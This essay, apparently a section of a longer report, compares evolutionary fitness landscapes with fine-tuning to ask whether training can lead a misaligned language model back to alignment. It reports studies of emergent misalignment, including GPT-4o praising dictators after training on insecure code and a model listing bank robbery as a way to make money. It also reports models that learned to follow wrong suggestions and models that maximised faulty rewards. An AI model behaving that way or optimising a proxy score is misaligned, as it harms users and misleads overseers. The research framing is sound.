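# Can repeated fine-tuning turn a misaligned model into an aligned one? Fitness landscapes and the evidence from machine learning

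## What does it mean to climb from a misaligned optimum to an aligned one?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an AI model. Developers use it to turn a raw predictor of text into an assistant, and again when the assistant behaves badly. A model is *aligned*, roughly, when it acts as the people it works for intend and without harming others, and *misaligned* when it tends to act against them. Fine-tuning changes a model in many small steps, each meant to raise some measure of its performance. A misaligned model might therefore improve step by step until it is aligned. It might also get stuck before then, in a state where no small change raises the measure.

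Biologists have studied a similar problem since 1932. Natural selection also works by small improvements, and the American geneticist Sewall Wright wondered how a species could reach the best combination of genes if it had to pass through worse ones on the way. His question grew into the theory of *fitness landscapes*, which now includes many mathematical results on when small improvements lead to the best combination and when they stop short of it. How much of this theory applies to AI depends on how closely training resembles evolution.

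### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections. Each connection has a strength, called its *weight*, and a large model has billions of weights. Training sets them automatically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this process as adjusting the weights when the model makes mistakes. The final weights determine what the model does with any input.

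*Pretraining* comes first and takes weeks or months. The model trains on billions or trillions of examples. If the examples are text, it learns to predict the next word or fragment of a word. The result is called a base model, and it does little besides continue text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied the right name and then continued with text about senators, a treaty on plant varieties and the Gregorian calendar.

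In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model still learns to predict the next word, but it does so by imitating a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions followed by good answers.

In *reward-based fine-tuning*, or reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers of its own rather than imitating examples. Each answer is scored, and the update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Sometimes a program can score the answers, for instance by checking a sum. Where quality is a matter of judgement, developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. The reward model then scores the answers.

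*Preference optimisation* also starts from pairs of answers but skips the separate reward model. Its best-known form, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the weights so that the preferred answer gains probability over the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model called the *reference model*. A penalty keeps the new model close to this copy. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) groups this method with reinforcement learning because both learn from human feedback, while supervised fine-tuning only imitates example answers. Reinforcement learning and preference optimisation together make up *feedback-based fine-tuning*.

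Any of these methods can train a *low-rank adapter* (LoRA), which takes much less memory than training the whole model. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses W + BA (leaving aside a scaling factor), where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. The number of columns in B is the adapter's rank. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 32 has about 262,000, and an adapter of rank 1 has 8,192.

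Each round of training with these methods raises some number, which we will call its *training score*. In supervised fine-tuning, the training score is the probability that the model gives to the example answers, and in reward-based fine-tuning, it is the average reward.

### Wright's landscape

Wright presented his picture at a genetics congress in 1932 as an accessible version of mathematics that had intimidated his colleagues. A *genotype* is an organism's complete set of gene variants. Two genotypes are *neighbours* if they differ at a single position, so a single mutation can turn one into the other. Each genotype's height is its fitness, meaning its success at reproducing. A *peak* is a genotype whose neighbours are all lower, and a *valley* is the lower ground between two peaks.

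Wright estimated that a species has about 10<sup>1000</sup> possible gene combinations and about 10<sup>800</sup> peaks (Skipper and Dietrich 2012, *Sewall Wright's Adaptive Landscape*). He expected so many peaks because a gene that helps in one combination may do harm in another, which geneticists call *epistasis*. Selection "will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", Wright wrote, but it then leaves the species there, because reaching a higher peak would mean first crossing a valley of lower fitness. Ronald Fisher doubted that real landscapes look like this. He argued in a letter of 1931 that when there are thousands of dimensions to move in, a point that seems to be a summit will usually have some direction that still leads up.

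*Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (Krug and Oros, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with two small landscapes. Both have three genes with two variants each, 0 and 1. The eight genotypes sit at the corners of a cube, and its edges join genotypes that differ by one mutation. In the simpler landscape, 111 is the only peak, and a population at 000 can acquire the three mutations in any of the six possible orders, with fitness rising at every step. In the other landscape, 111 is still the highest point, but 100 is also a peak. Two of the six orders now fail because they begin with the mutation that leads to 100, from which any one mutation lowers fitness. The other four still lead to 111. Each is an *accessible path*, which *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) defines as a succession of single mutations that each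 raise fitness.

Researchers have already described machine learning in terms of fitness landscapes. In machine learning, the *loss* is a measure of error that training lowers. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (2023) traces the field's "loss landscapes" to fitness landscapes turned upside down. In *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, Vanchurin (2026) explicitly matches the genotype to the weights and treats the loss as the negative of fitness.

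| In evolution | In training |
|---|---|
| Genotype | One setting of all the weights |
| Phenotype, the organism's traits | The model's behaviour |
| Fitness | Training score |
| Mutation | Update to the weights |

The second row differs slightly from Vanchurin, who matches the phenotype with the activity of the network's units. Outward behaviour is a more useful match here. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) provides a precedent by studying the map from a network's weights to the function it computes. The last row is the loosest match, because mutations arise at random and selection sorts them afterwards, whereas a training algorithm calculates which direction is uphill before it changes the weights.

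### Behaviour, disposition and score

Behaviour is what a model does with a particular input. A *disposition* is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, including ones that never came up in training. Declining to explain how to make a particular poison is behaviour, whereas reluctance to help people hurt each other is a disposition. Alignment is mostly a matter of dispositions, because nobody can train a model on every situation it will meet. But raters and graders judge behaviour, so their feedback changes dispositions as a side effect.

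Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, work out how large the side effect is. They treat a model's possible answers as a population, with each training step changing how common each answer is. Let s be the amount of some trait in an answer (flattery, say), T the average of s over everything the model might answer, and ω the factor by which one training step multiplies the probability of an answer. Then the change in the average is

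ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

This is the Price equation, which biologists have used since 1970 to follow a trait from one generation to the next. For a trait we can read directly from the answer, Δs is zero and only the covariance remains. Even if no one rewarded the trait, it spreads when the answers that training favours happen to have more of it.

In their experiment, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice sums, each with a remark that another person had suggested one of the options. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Across runs, they varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90% of the time. After 100 updates, they tested the models on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. Models from runs where the suggestion had been right at least half the time followed almost all of the wrong ones. Few people would object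 to rewarding correct arithmetic, but in these runs it produced models that follow suggestions even when they are wrong.

A model can score highly in training without being aligned, even when the score looks unobjectionable. This mismatch is harder to avoid when the score comes from human preferences, because the reward model only approximates what people want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns that training can optimize it too far.

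### How researchers make a misaligned model

Researchers who study the way back from misalignment now usually start with a model that shows *emergent misalignment*, broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. When they presented the same code as teaching material for a security course, most of the effect went away, so the code alone cannot explain it.

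*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful definition. It requires that fine-tuning caused the increase in misaligned behaviour and that the change is more than a loss of ability. Both the prompts and the bad content must also lie outside the subject of the training data, so bad medical advice does not count if the model was trained to give it.

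Researchers have since produced the effect in many other ways, even by training only a rank-1 adapter. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. The team also got the effect from reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers from the reasoning model o3-mini. This result matters for the comparison with evolution because a grader gives only one number per answer, about as little information as survival gives. Wang and colleagues take it as a hint that the model already contains something like a misaligned character, which even this little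 information can bring out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports their interpretation. Blocking a small set of internal directions that were present before any bad training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding those directions to an untouched model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases.

Researchers disagree about how reliable the recipe is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, concentrated in families with more than 200 billion weights. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Some of the disagreement probably comes from measurement, since most studies rely on a few dozen questions at most and one AI judge. To replace these, Domingues and colleagues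 built a benchmark of 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, from deception to discrimination, and compared 8 models across 13 bad datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways. In landscape terms, misaligned models occupy a large region, and two models with the same overall rate may start far apart in it.

### What it can mean to be stuck

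A *misaligned optimum* is a misaligned state that the current training no longer improves, because every small change lowers the training score or leaves it the same. At least three situations fit that description, and they need different remedies.

Suppose a higher score always means a better-aligned model, and the model has reached a local peak. Someone who types fast with two fingers is in a similar position. Words per minute is a fair measure of typing, and touch-typing would eventually be faster, but it is slower for the first few weeks. A typist who insisted on getting faster every day would never switch. This is the problem Wright described, and the way out involves either a temporary drop in score or a step large enough to cross the valley.

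A training score can also fail to distinguish good behaviour from bad. A supermarket manager who rates cashiers only by items scanned per minute will give a courteous cashier and an equally fast rude one the same rating. Connected model states with equal scores form a *plateau*, which biologists call a neutral network, and nothing in the training moves the model towards the better end of it. A score that measures only how well a model imitates insecure code should produce such a plateau, since a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise decent should score as well as one that also praises dictators. Two papers suggest instead that the well-behaved states score slightly lower, so that the landscape slopes gently towards misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning and found no strong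 runs with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* may help to explain why: its models mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, and in most cases stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90% of the task performance. Neither search was exhaustive, though, and varying the learning schedule is a fairly imprecise way to find a particular state in a space with billions of dimensions.

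Finally, the model may have reached the true top of a faulty score. If a call centre pays its staff for short calls, its best earner will be someone who hangs up on customers. The o3-mini models in Wang and colleagues' experiment were in much the same position. All but one eventually reached the maximum of their grader's reward, and the ones rewarded for wrong answers grew more misaligned as training went on. A better method of climbing would only have got them there sooner, so the remedy is to change the score.

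Changing the score also changes which states are optima. A model just trained on insecure code is at or near the top of the score for insecure code. When developers start training it on good answers instead, the model is most likely partway up a slope of the new score. If the new training restores good behaviour, the experiment has shown that training can climb that slope. Escaping a local peak of a sound score is harder, and the experiment may not have tested it.

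Whether fine-tuning can make a misaligned model aligned therefore depends on three questions. The first is whether there is a path from the model's present weights to an aligned state that raises the training score at every step. The second is whether training will follow that path if it exists. Krug and Oros's second cube shows that the existence of a path does not guarantee this. Four direct accessible paths lead from 000 to the highest peak, but a population that moves at random to any fitter neighbour will finish on the lower peak half the time. It has a one in three chance of stepping there immediately, and a further one in six chance of getting there later by undoing a mutation. The third question is whether a model that does reach the highest point is aligned or has only learned what the score rewards.

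## When does an evolving population get stuck below the highest peak?

A population's chance of getting stuck depends on how many lower peaks the landscape has and how often a climb ends on one of them. Both depend on epistasis, which means that a mutation's effect varies with the other genes present. Without epistasis, the landscape would have a single peak, and a population could collect the helpful mutations in any order.

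Most of the theory assumes that the environment stays the same and that the population acquires one mutation at a time, keeping it only if it raises fitness. Biologists call the resulting series of steps an *adaptive walk*. (Real populations can sometimes cross a valley, for instance by chance, by recombining their genes or when the environment changes.)

### Three kinds of epistasis

Take two genes, each with an original variant 0 and a mutant variant 1. Pahujani and Krug (2025), in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, measure the interaction between the two mutations as

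ε = f(11) + f(00) − f(10) − f(01),

where f is fitness. This is the fitness of the double mutant minus the fitness we would expect from adding up the effects of the two mutations on their own. The numbers below are invented to show the possibilities.

| Epistasis | 00 | 10 | 01 | 11 | ε | Uphill orders from 00 to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| Magnitude | 10 | 12 | 13 | 19 | 4 | 2 |
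| Simple sign | 10 | 9 | 13 | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Reciprocal sign | 10 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 8 | 0 |

In *magnitude epistasis*, the other gene changes the size of a mutation's effect but not its direction. The mutation in the second gene adds 3 to fitness by itself and 7 if the first gene has already mutated. Fitness still rises at each step, whichever gene mutates first.

In *sign epistasis*, a mutation helps or harms depending on the other genes. In the third row, mutating the first gene lowers fitness by 1 at the start but raises it by 2 once the second gene has mutated, so fitness rises at every step only if the second gene mutates first. When both mutations behave this way, the epistasis is *reciprocal*. In the last row, each mutation is harmful alone, but the two together raise fitness by half. Similarly, someone who replaces only a lock or only its key can no longer open the door. The population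 at 00 is on a peak, and the better genotype is two mutations away across a valley.

The size of ε is a poor guide to whether a population will get stuck, because only a change in the sign of a mutation's effect can block a path. If we raised the double mutant's fitness in the magnitude row from 19 to 1,000, fitness would still rise at each step, whichever mutation came first.

### What several peaks require

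Poelwijk, Tanase-Nicola and colleagues (2011), in *Reciprocal sign epistasis is a necessary condition for multi-peaked fitness landscapes*, proved that a landscape with more than one peak must contain reciprocal sign epistasis somewhere. To see why, suppose that no two genotypes have equal fitness and that a hiker walks between two peaks by the route whose lowest point is highest. Call that lowest genotype V, and the genotypes just before and after it A and B. Both are higher than V, and each differs from it by one mutation. A fourth genotype, D, has both mutations. If D were higher than V, the hiker could go from A to B through D and stay above V, so D must be lower than V. A and B are therefore both higher than V and D, which is reciprocal sign epistasis.

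Srivastava and colleagues report a later generalisation that a landscape with n peaks must contain at least n − 1 instances of reciprocal sign epistasis.

Reciprocal sign epistasis does not, however, guarantee a second peak. Adding a third gene to the last row of the table gives a counterexample. While the third gene is in its original state, 000, 100, 010 and 110 keep their fitness values of 10, 9, 8 and 15. Once it mutates, 001, 101, 011 and 111 have fitness 11, 12, 13 and 14. The population can now go from 000 to 001, then to 101 and 111, and finally to 110 by undoing the third mutation. Its fitness rises from 10 to 11, 12, 14 and 15, and 110 is the only peak among the eight genotypes. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) gives a similar example, in which reciprocal sign epistasis blocks only the shortest paths.

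The results in *Occurrences of reciprocal sign epistasis in single- and multi-peaked theoretical fitness landscapes* (Riehl, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) imply that a landscape with very many genes can have only one peak even when nearly every pair of mutations shows reciprocal sign epistasis. So finding the pattern in a few pairs of genes doesn't show that the population can get stuck. Finding it nowhere in the landscape would rule out a second peak.

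Even that inference needs a qualification when some mutations have no effect. Ivankov and Zorin (2026), in *Sign epistasis can be absent in multi-peaked landscapes with neutral mutations*, pointed out that the 2011 proof had tacitly excluded such mutations. Suppose that on a cube of three genes 000 has fitness 2, 111 has fitness 3 and the other six genotypes have fitness 1. There are two peaks with a flat valley between them. Yet if we hold any one gene fixed, neither of the other two mutations switches between helpful and harmful depending on whether the other is present. Reciprocal sign epistasis reappears only if we treat two of the mutations as a single change. The combined change and the remaining mutation are then each harmful alone but beneficial together. They proved that a version of the theorem with grouped mutations always holds. Measurement error makes many small effects indistinguishable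 from zero, so biologists may be unable to detect the pattern in real data even when several peaks exist.

### Five mutations that make a bacterium resistant

The best-known experimental test involved the enzyme β-lactamase, which bacteria use to break down penicillin and related antibiotics. Five mutations in its gene together increase resistance about 100,000-fold, and a bacterium could acquire them in 120 orders. *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins* (Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues, 2006) found that only 18 of these orders increased resistance at every step. Each of the other 102 included at least one step that did not, because four of the five mutations fail to increase resistance in some combinations.

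Weinreich stressed in the Harvard Gazette (2006) that each path consisted entirely of mutations that jointly improve resistance, so the fact that most mutations are harmful does not explain the blocked paths. A population that meets a harmful mutation can wait for a different one and gets stuck only if none of its neighbours is better, so 18 open paths out of 120 does not mean a 15% chance of success. Weinreich and colleagues concluded that evolution would probably repeat the same few paths if it started again, because many of the 18 were themselves very unlikely.

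A path may also appear blocked because biologists have measured the wrong thing. Fifteen mutations in part of the spike protein separate the original Wuhan strain of the Covid virus from the Omicron BA.1 variant. They can occur in about 1.3 trillion orders, and one study found that no order strengthened the virus's binding to human cells at every step. Omicron still evolved, and Pahujani and Krug relay the study's explanation that it spread by evading immunity rather than by binding more tightly, so binding strength was a poor measure of fitness.

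### Why a rougher landscape can have more ways up

A landscape of a hundred genes has about 10<sup>30</sup> genotypes, too many to measure. Theorists therefore assign fitness values at random, using rules that set how rugged the landscape is, and work out what a typical landscape looks like.

The roughest landscape is that of the *House-of-Cards model*, in which each genotype's fitness is an independent random number, so a mutant's fitness is unrelated to its parent's. With 100 genes of two variants each, every genotype has 100 neighbours. It is a peak if its fitness is the highest of the 101 random numbers, which has a 1 in 101 chance. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> genotypes, so about 10<sup>28</sup> of them are peaks. Pahujani and Krug see this as one way to settle the dispute between Wright and Fisher, since a randomly chosen genotype is unlikely to be a peak, as Fisher argued, but there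 are still enormous numbers of peaks, as Wright argued.

In Stuart Kauffman's *NK model*, fitness is a sum of contributions, each of which depends on a small group of genes. N is the number of genes, and K is the number of other genes each one interacts with. In a simple version, the 100 genes form 50 separate pairs, and each of a pair's four combinations contributes a random amount to fitness. A pair has 4/3 peaks on average, so the whole landscape has about (4/3)<sup>50</sup>, or 1.8 million, which is about 22 orders of magnitude fewer than in the House-of-Cards model.

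The *Rough Mount Fuji model* starts with a smooth slope towards one genotype and adds a random bump or dip at every point. The steeper the slope relative to the bumps and dips, the fewer the peaks.

Suppose that a population differs from the highest peak at all 100 genes. Perhaps surprisingly, it is less likely to have an uphill path to that peak in the paired landscape than in the House of Cards. We can calculate both chances from formulas given by Krug and Oros. In the paired landscape, a path exists only if every pair can reach its best combination. A pair is stuck from the start if its present combination is better than both of the single changes, which happens a third of the time. The chance that none of the 50 pairs is stuck is (2/3)<sup>50</sup>, or less than two in a billion. In a large House-of-Cards landscape, the chance that a path exists is about 12%.

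The scaffolding from the three-gene cube explains this. In the paired landscape, a blocked pair stays blocked whatever happens elsewhere in the genome, because no other gene affects it. In the House of Cards, every mutation elsewhere changes the fitness of all four combinations of a pair, so a blocked path may open after a few other mutations. Any particular roundabout path is very unlikely to go uphill all the way, but there are so many that one often does. Near the point where such uphill paths first become likely, they are typically only about 25% longer than the direct ones.

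In the Rough Mount Fuji model, fewer peaks do go with better access to the favoured genotype. The chance that a direct uphill path to it exists approaches certainty as the number of genes grows, however gentle the overall slope. We can therefore infer little from the number of peaks about whether a path exists unless we also know how the genes interact.

If a mutation always helps less, or harms more, when other mutations are already present, a landscape can have many peaks, and every one is accessible from the original genotype, whatever the order of the mutations. This condition holds, for example, if each mutation raises the level of some enzyme, an intermediate level is best, and fitness falls faster the further the level rises above it. At a peak, each mutation present must be helping, or the population could improve by losing it. Each must help at least as much when fewer of the others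 are present, so every step on the way up was beneficial too. With ten genes, such a landscape can have as many as 252 peaks. Pahujani and Krug note that nobody yet knows how many biological landscapes satisfy this condition.

The existence of a path to the highest peak is still a poor guide to where populations end up. *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes* (Li and Zhang, 2025) simulated adaptive walks on landscapes with nine positions and four variants at each, and recorded how many ended on the highest 14% of peaks. On Rough Mount Fuji landscapes, the share fell from 96% to 26% as the random part of fitness grew and made the landscape more rugged. On House-of-Cards landscapes, it was about 25%. These landscapes have many paths to the highest peak, but they also have many lower peaks where a walk can end before reaching it.

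The paired landscape has the reverse problem. A population that starts with every gene different from the highest peak has a two-in-a-billion chance of reaching it. This is less serious than it sounds, because a blocked pair does not stop the others from improving. On average, two-thirds of the pairs still reach their best combination.

### Detours through extra dimensions

In the cube example, the third gene gave the population a way around a valley that it could not cross by changing only the first two genes. Biologists call this an *extra-dimensional bypass*. A single gene with more than two variants can also provide one. A population that cannot go directly from variant 0 to variant 1 may be able to get there through variant 2.

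In the House-of-Cards model, the chance of a path from the most distant genotype to the highest peak rises from about 12% with two variants per site to 49% with the four letters of DNA. In *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*, Wu and colleagues (2016) measured nearly 150,000 of the 160,000 possible combinations of 20 amino acids at four positions in a bacterial protein. They found that indirect paths made adaptation easier there too, but estimated that a population would usually take one of only a few available paths.

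Biologists measure only a small part of a much larger landscape, so they probably miss many detours. They can also count detours that do not exist in nature, because the genetic code does not allow every amino acid to change into every other through a single mutation. Such restrictions can remove every uphill path between distant genotypes, even from the least fit to the most fit. This happens in a large House-of-Cards landscape if a gene's variants are copy numbers that change by one at a time.

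Extra dimensions also create more uphill paths to lower peaks. Srivastava and colleagues describe simulations on Rough Mount Fuji landscapes in which adding variants increased the number of uphill paths to the highest peak. The number of paths to other peaks grew even faster, so a smaller share of all uphill paths led to the highest one.

### Paths that are too long to finish

A population can also fail to reach the highest peak without getting stuck, because the uphill path it follows can be too long. On a cube of three genes, opposite corners are three mutations apart, but the longest path between them that never repeats a genotype takes seven steps and visits all eight corners. If fitness rises all along this path, a population may take all seven steps, even though shorter uphill routes exist. The longest possible detour grows exponentially with the number of genes.

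In 2019 Artem Kaznatcheev constructed landscapes with a single peak and no reciprocal sign epistasis, where a population that always takes the best available mutation still needs an astronomical number of steps to reach the peak. Srivastava and colleagues cite one with only 120 genes, where the climb would take longer than the age of the universe even if a new mutation spread through the whole population every second.

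They also warn against applying this directly to nature, because nobody knows whether such landscapes are common or even exist there, and the models simplify evolution drastically. The constructions came from computer science, where researchers deliberately design difficult cases to test search methods. A related result suggests that the problem may extend beyond contrived cases. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) showed that on many landscapes the time to find a new function grows exponentially with the length of the genetic sequence, even when selection favours progress over a broad region. So even if a landscape is proven to have no lower peaks, a population may not reach the highest one in a reasonable time.

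### A quarter of a million bacteria

Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues tested Wright's worry on an unusually large scale in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023). They edited the *E. coli* gene for dihydrofolate reductase, an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim attacks. They varied nine DNA letters, which specify three amino acids, and measured how well bacteria with more than 260,000 of the 262,144 possible variants grew in the presence of the drug. They found 514 peaks, but about 76% of simulated adaptive walks from random starting points ended on one of the 74 highest, which make up 14% of the total.

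Krug and Oros report that a typical high peak was accessible from about 69% of the genotypes. Papkou and colleagues suggested that this explained their result, because more walks should end at a peak that can be reached from more starting points.

Li and Zhang reproduced the 76% almost exactly, then ran the same analysis on five other landscapes, including a yeast RNA gene, the Covid spike protein and a fluorescent protein from a sea anemone. Across the six, the share of walks that ended on the highest 14% of peaks ranged from 32% to 97%. Every share was above 14%, so walks do favour the higher peaks, but the 76% for the *E. coli* gene is not a general rule.

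Higher peaks were accessible from more genotypes in all six landscapes, but this does not explain the differences in success between them either. The relationship was strongest for the fluorescent protein, which had the lowest share of successful walks. In simulated landscapes, Li and Zhang found that ruggedness had about 63 times as much weight as this relationship in predicting success.

Li and Zhang also questioned whether the *E. coli* landscape is as rugged as it looks. The 514 peaks come from a reduced map of 135,178 genotypes, from which Papkou and colleagues had excluded variants that barely grew and had no working neighbours. The full map has 4,055 peaks, and 69% of walks on it end on the highest 14%. For the reduced map, Krug and Oros had estimated that random fitness values would produce about 644 peaks, which would make the real landscape almost as rugged as possible. Their estimate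 assumed that most working variants have only working neighbours. When Li and Zhang shuffled the fitness values of the working variants, they found about 1,487 peaks, nearly three times the real number. On a Rough Mount Fuji landscape of similar size and ruggedness, at least as many walks succeed as on the reduced map. Li and Zhang conclude that the 76% was surprising mainly because nobody had worked out what to expect.

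This seems the better reading of the evidence, but neither side can say much about whole organisms. Li and Zhang acknowledge that errors in measuring fitness make landscapes look more rugged than they are, so the true shares may be higher. Their landscapes also have between 4 and 15 variable positions, while a real genome has vastly more and therefore many more possible detours. Any change in drug dose or temperature would produce a different landscape. In *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, Li, Majic and Westmann (2026) add that growth in a simplified laboratory setting may not reflect fitness in nature. They still think ruggedness may often make evolution less predictable instead of trapping it, because populations can reach different but similarly good peaks.

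### A measure based on where populations end up

Counting peaks, counting paths and measuring slopes can all give the wrong impression of how easily a population climbs. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose a measure based on the outcome, which they call *navigational ruggedness*:

R = 1 − Σ (chance of reaching the peak × its height relative to the highest peak),

where the sum runs over all peaks. R is 0 if every population reaches the highest peak, and it increases as populations finish lower down.

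Suppose a landscape has three peaks with relative heights of 1, 0.9 and 0.4, and populations reach them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The average height reached is 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.82, so R = 0.18. Four out of five populations get stuck below the highest peak, but most of them lose only a tenth of the possible fitness. Swapping the probabilities of the two lower peaks would raise R to 0.38, even though the number of peaks, their heights and the chance of reaching the highest one would stay the same.

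Because R is an average, it does not distinguish between many small losses and a few large ones. In the first example, the fifth of populations that finish at 0.4 account for two-thirds of the total loss. R also depends on where populations start and on the rule for which beneficial mutation spreads, so two researchers can get different values for the same landscape. R does not measure how long the climb takes, either. Kaznatcheev's landscape has an R of 0 because a population would eventually reach the only peak, even though the climb would take longer than the current age of the universe.

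## Does gradient descent meet the valleys that can stop evolution?

An evolving population gets stuck on a low peak when every available mutation makes it worse. A neural network has far more ways to change than the genes that biologists have mapped, and *gradient descent*, the method behind nearly all training, calculates which changes will help before it makes them. Gradient descent should therefore get stuck on poor peaks much less often than evolution does. But the height of a peak here is only the training score, and a model with a high score can still be misaligned.

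We will follow biologists in drawing the landscape so that higher is better. Machine-learning researchers usually plot the loss, so their minima are our peaks and their barriers are our valleys.

### Blind steps and calculated steps

Evolution relies on random mutations, whereas gradient descent calculates, for every weight, how much the score would change if that weight rose slightly. These numbers form the *gradient*, which points in the steepest uphill direction, and the algorithm moves all the weights a short distance that way. Using all the training data for each calculation would be slow, so developers use a small random batch of examples instead. In this version, called *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), each step goes in roughly the right direction, with some random error.

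Weights can also change by any amount, whereas a gene either mutates or does not. Take the earlier example of reciprocal sign epistasis, in which two mutations lower fitness from 10 to 9 and 8 on their own but raise it to 15 together. Suppose we replace each mutation with a dial that turns from 0 to 1, and fitness varies smoothly between the four known values:

f(x, y) = 10 − x − 2y + 8xy.

A population that makes one whole mutation at a time has to pass through a fitness of 9 or 8. Someone who turns both dials together can go through x = 1/4 and y = 1/8, where fitness is 9.75. This makes the valley only a quarter as deep, but doesn't remove it. At the start, turning either dial lowers fitness, so gradient descent would leave both at 0. A large random jump might land on the far side, but the gradient gives only the slope at the current position.

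### When selection becomes gradient descent

If mutations are small enough, selection follows the gradient without anyone calculating it. In *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (2026), Whitelam analysed a simple scheme in which a parent network produces several copies, each with a small random change to every weight, and the best copy replaces the parent unless the parent is better. Only the part of a tiny mutation that points along the gradient affects the score. Selection therefore favours mutations that point partly towards a better score, while their sideways parts are random and cancel out on average. As the mutations shrink, the average path becomes that of gradient descent with a fixed step length.

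Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) had already derived a similar equivalence in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* contains a related proof that the best of a group of random mutants approaches the gradient step as the group grows without limit and the step size shrinks to zero.

Selection ought to be hopelessly slow in a large network, because a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* puts the limit at about 100 weights, beyond which there is no realistic chance of a random change landing within even 30 degrees of it. Whitelam found that the cost depends less on the number of weights than on how the landscape curves. If each generation produces one mutant, selection is slower than gradient descent by a factor of about

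S = 2π × (sum of the curvatures in all directions) / (largest curvature).

On a surface that curves equally in every direction, this gives a factor of about six billion for a network with a billion weights. But real networks curve sharply in a few directions and hardly at all in most. Studies that Whitelam cites found that the k-th largest curvature falls off roughly as k<sup>−a</sup>, with a between 0.8 and 1.3. With that falloff, the formula gives a factor between about 25 and 2,000 for the same billion weights. Whitelam presents this as a scaling argument because it treats the landscape as one smooth hill, an assumption that real networks can break.

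Selection works on language models in practice. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports fine-tuning models with billions of weights using populations of only 30 mutants. The method combines all the mutants, weighted by their rewards, instead of keeping the best one. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) compared this method with GRPO, a common form of reward-based fine-tuning that uses gradients. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion weights, on arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. After 300 rounds, selection beat GRPO on all four tasks. On the puzzles, for example, selection scored 78.6% and GRPO scored 74.5%.

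The two methods reached these scores by very different routes. After 100 rounds on the first task, selection had moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO had. Hoy and colleagues explain this as a random walk in the many directions that barely affect the task, which is close to what biologists call neutral drift. Their theory predicts a squared distance of

α²dT/N,

where α is the learning rate, d the number of weights, T the number of rounds and N the population size. With their settings, this gives a distance of about 87 after one task and 173 after four. They measured 87.3 and 173.0. The drift was neutral only for the tasks in training, though. Over the four tasks, accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under selection but rose slightly under GRPO.

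The formal equivalence is less useful for the question of getting stuck. An infinitely small mutation can't jump across a valley of any width, so taking the limit removes one way evolution can leave a peak. Whitelam's derivation can also fail where the slope is gentle compared with the size of the mutations times the sharpest curvature. The slope is zero at the top of a peak, so the derivation can fail where it would matter most, as it did in a simulated network with 241 weights.

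The noise also differs. In Whitelam's scheme, it is equally strong in all sideways directions and uncorrelated between them. In SGD, it comes from the choice of examples, so two weights that matter for the same examples tend to move together. The equivalence also assumes a fixed landscape and leaves out recombination, by which real populations mix their genes. It is good support for using fitness landscapes to describe steady improvement, but conclusions about where training stops need evidence from neural networks.

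### Why low peaks may be rare

In the example with two dials, the lowest point on the best route is a *saddle point*. Like a mountain pass, it is level at the centre, with higher ground in some directions and lower ground in others, so it is not a summit.

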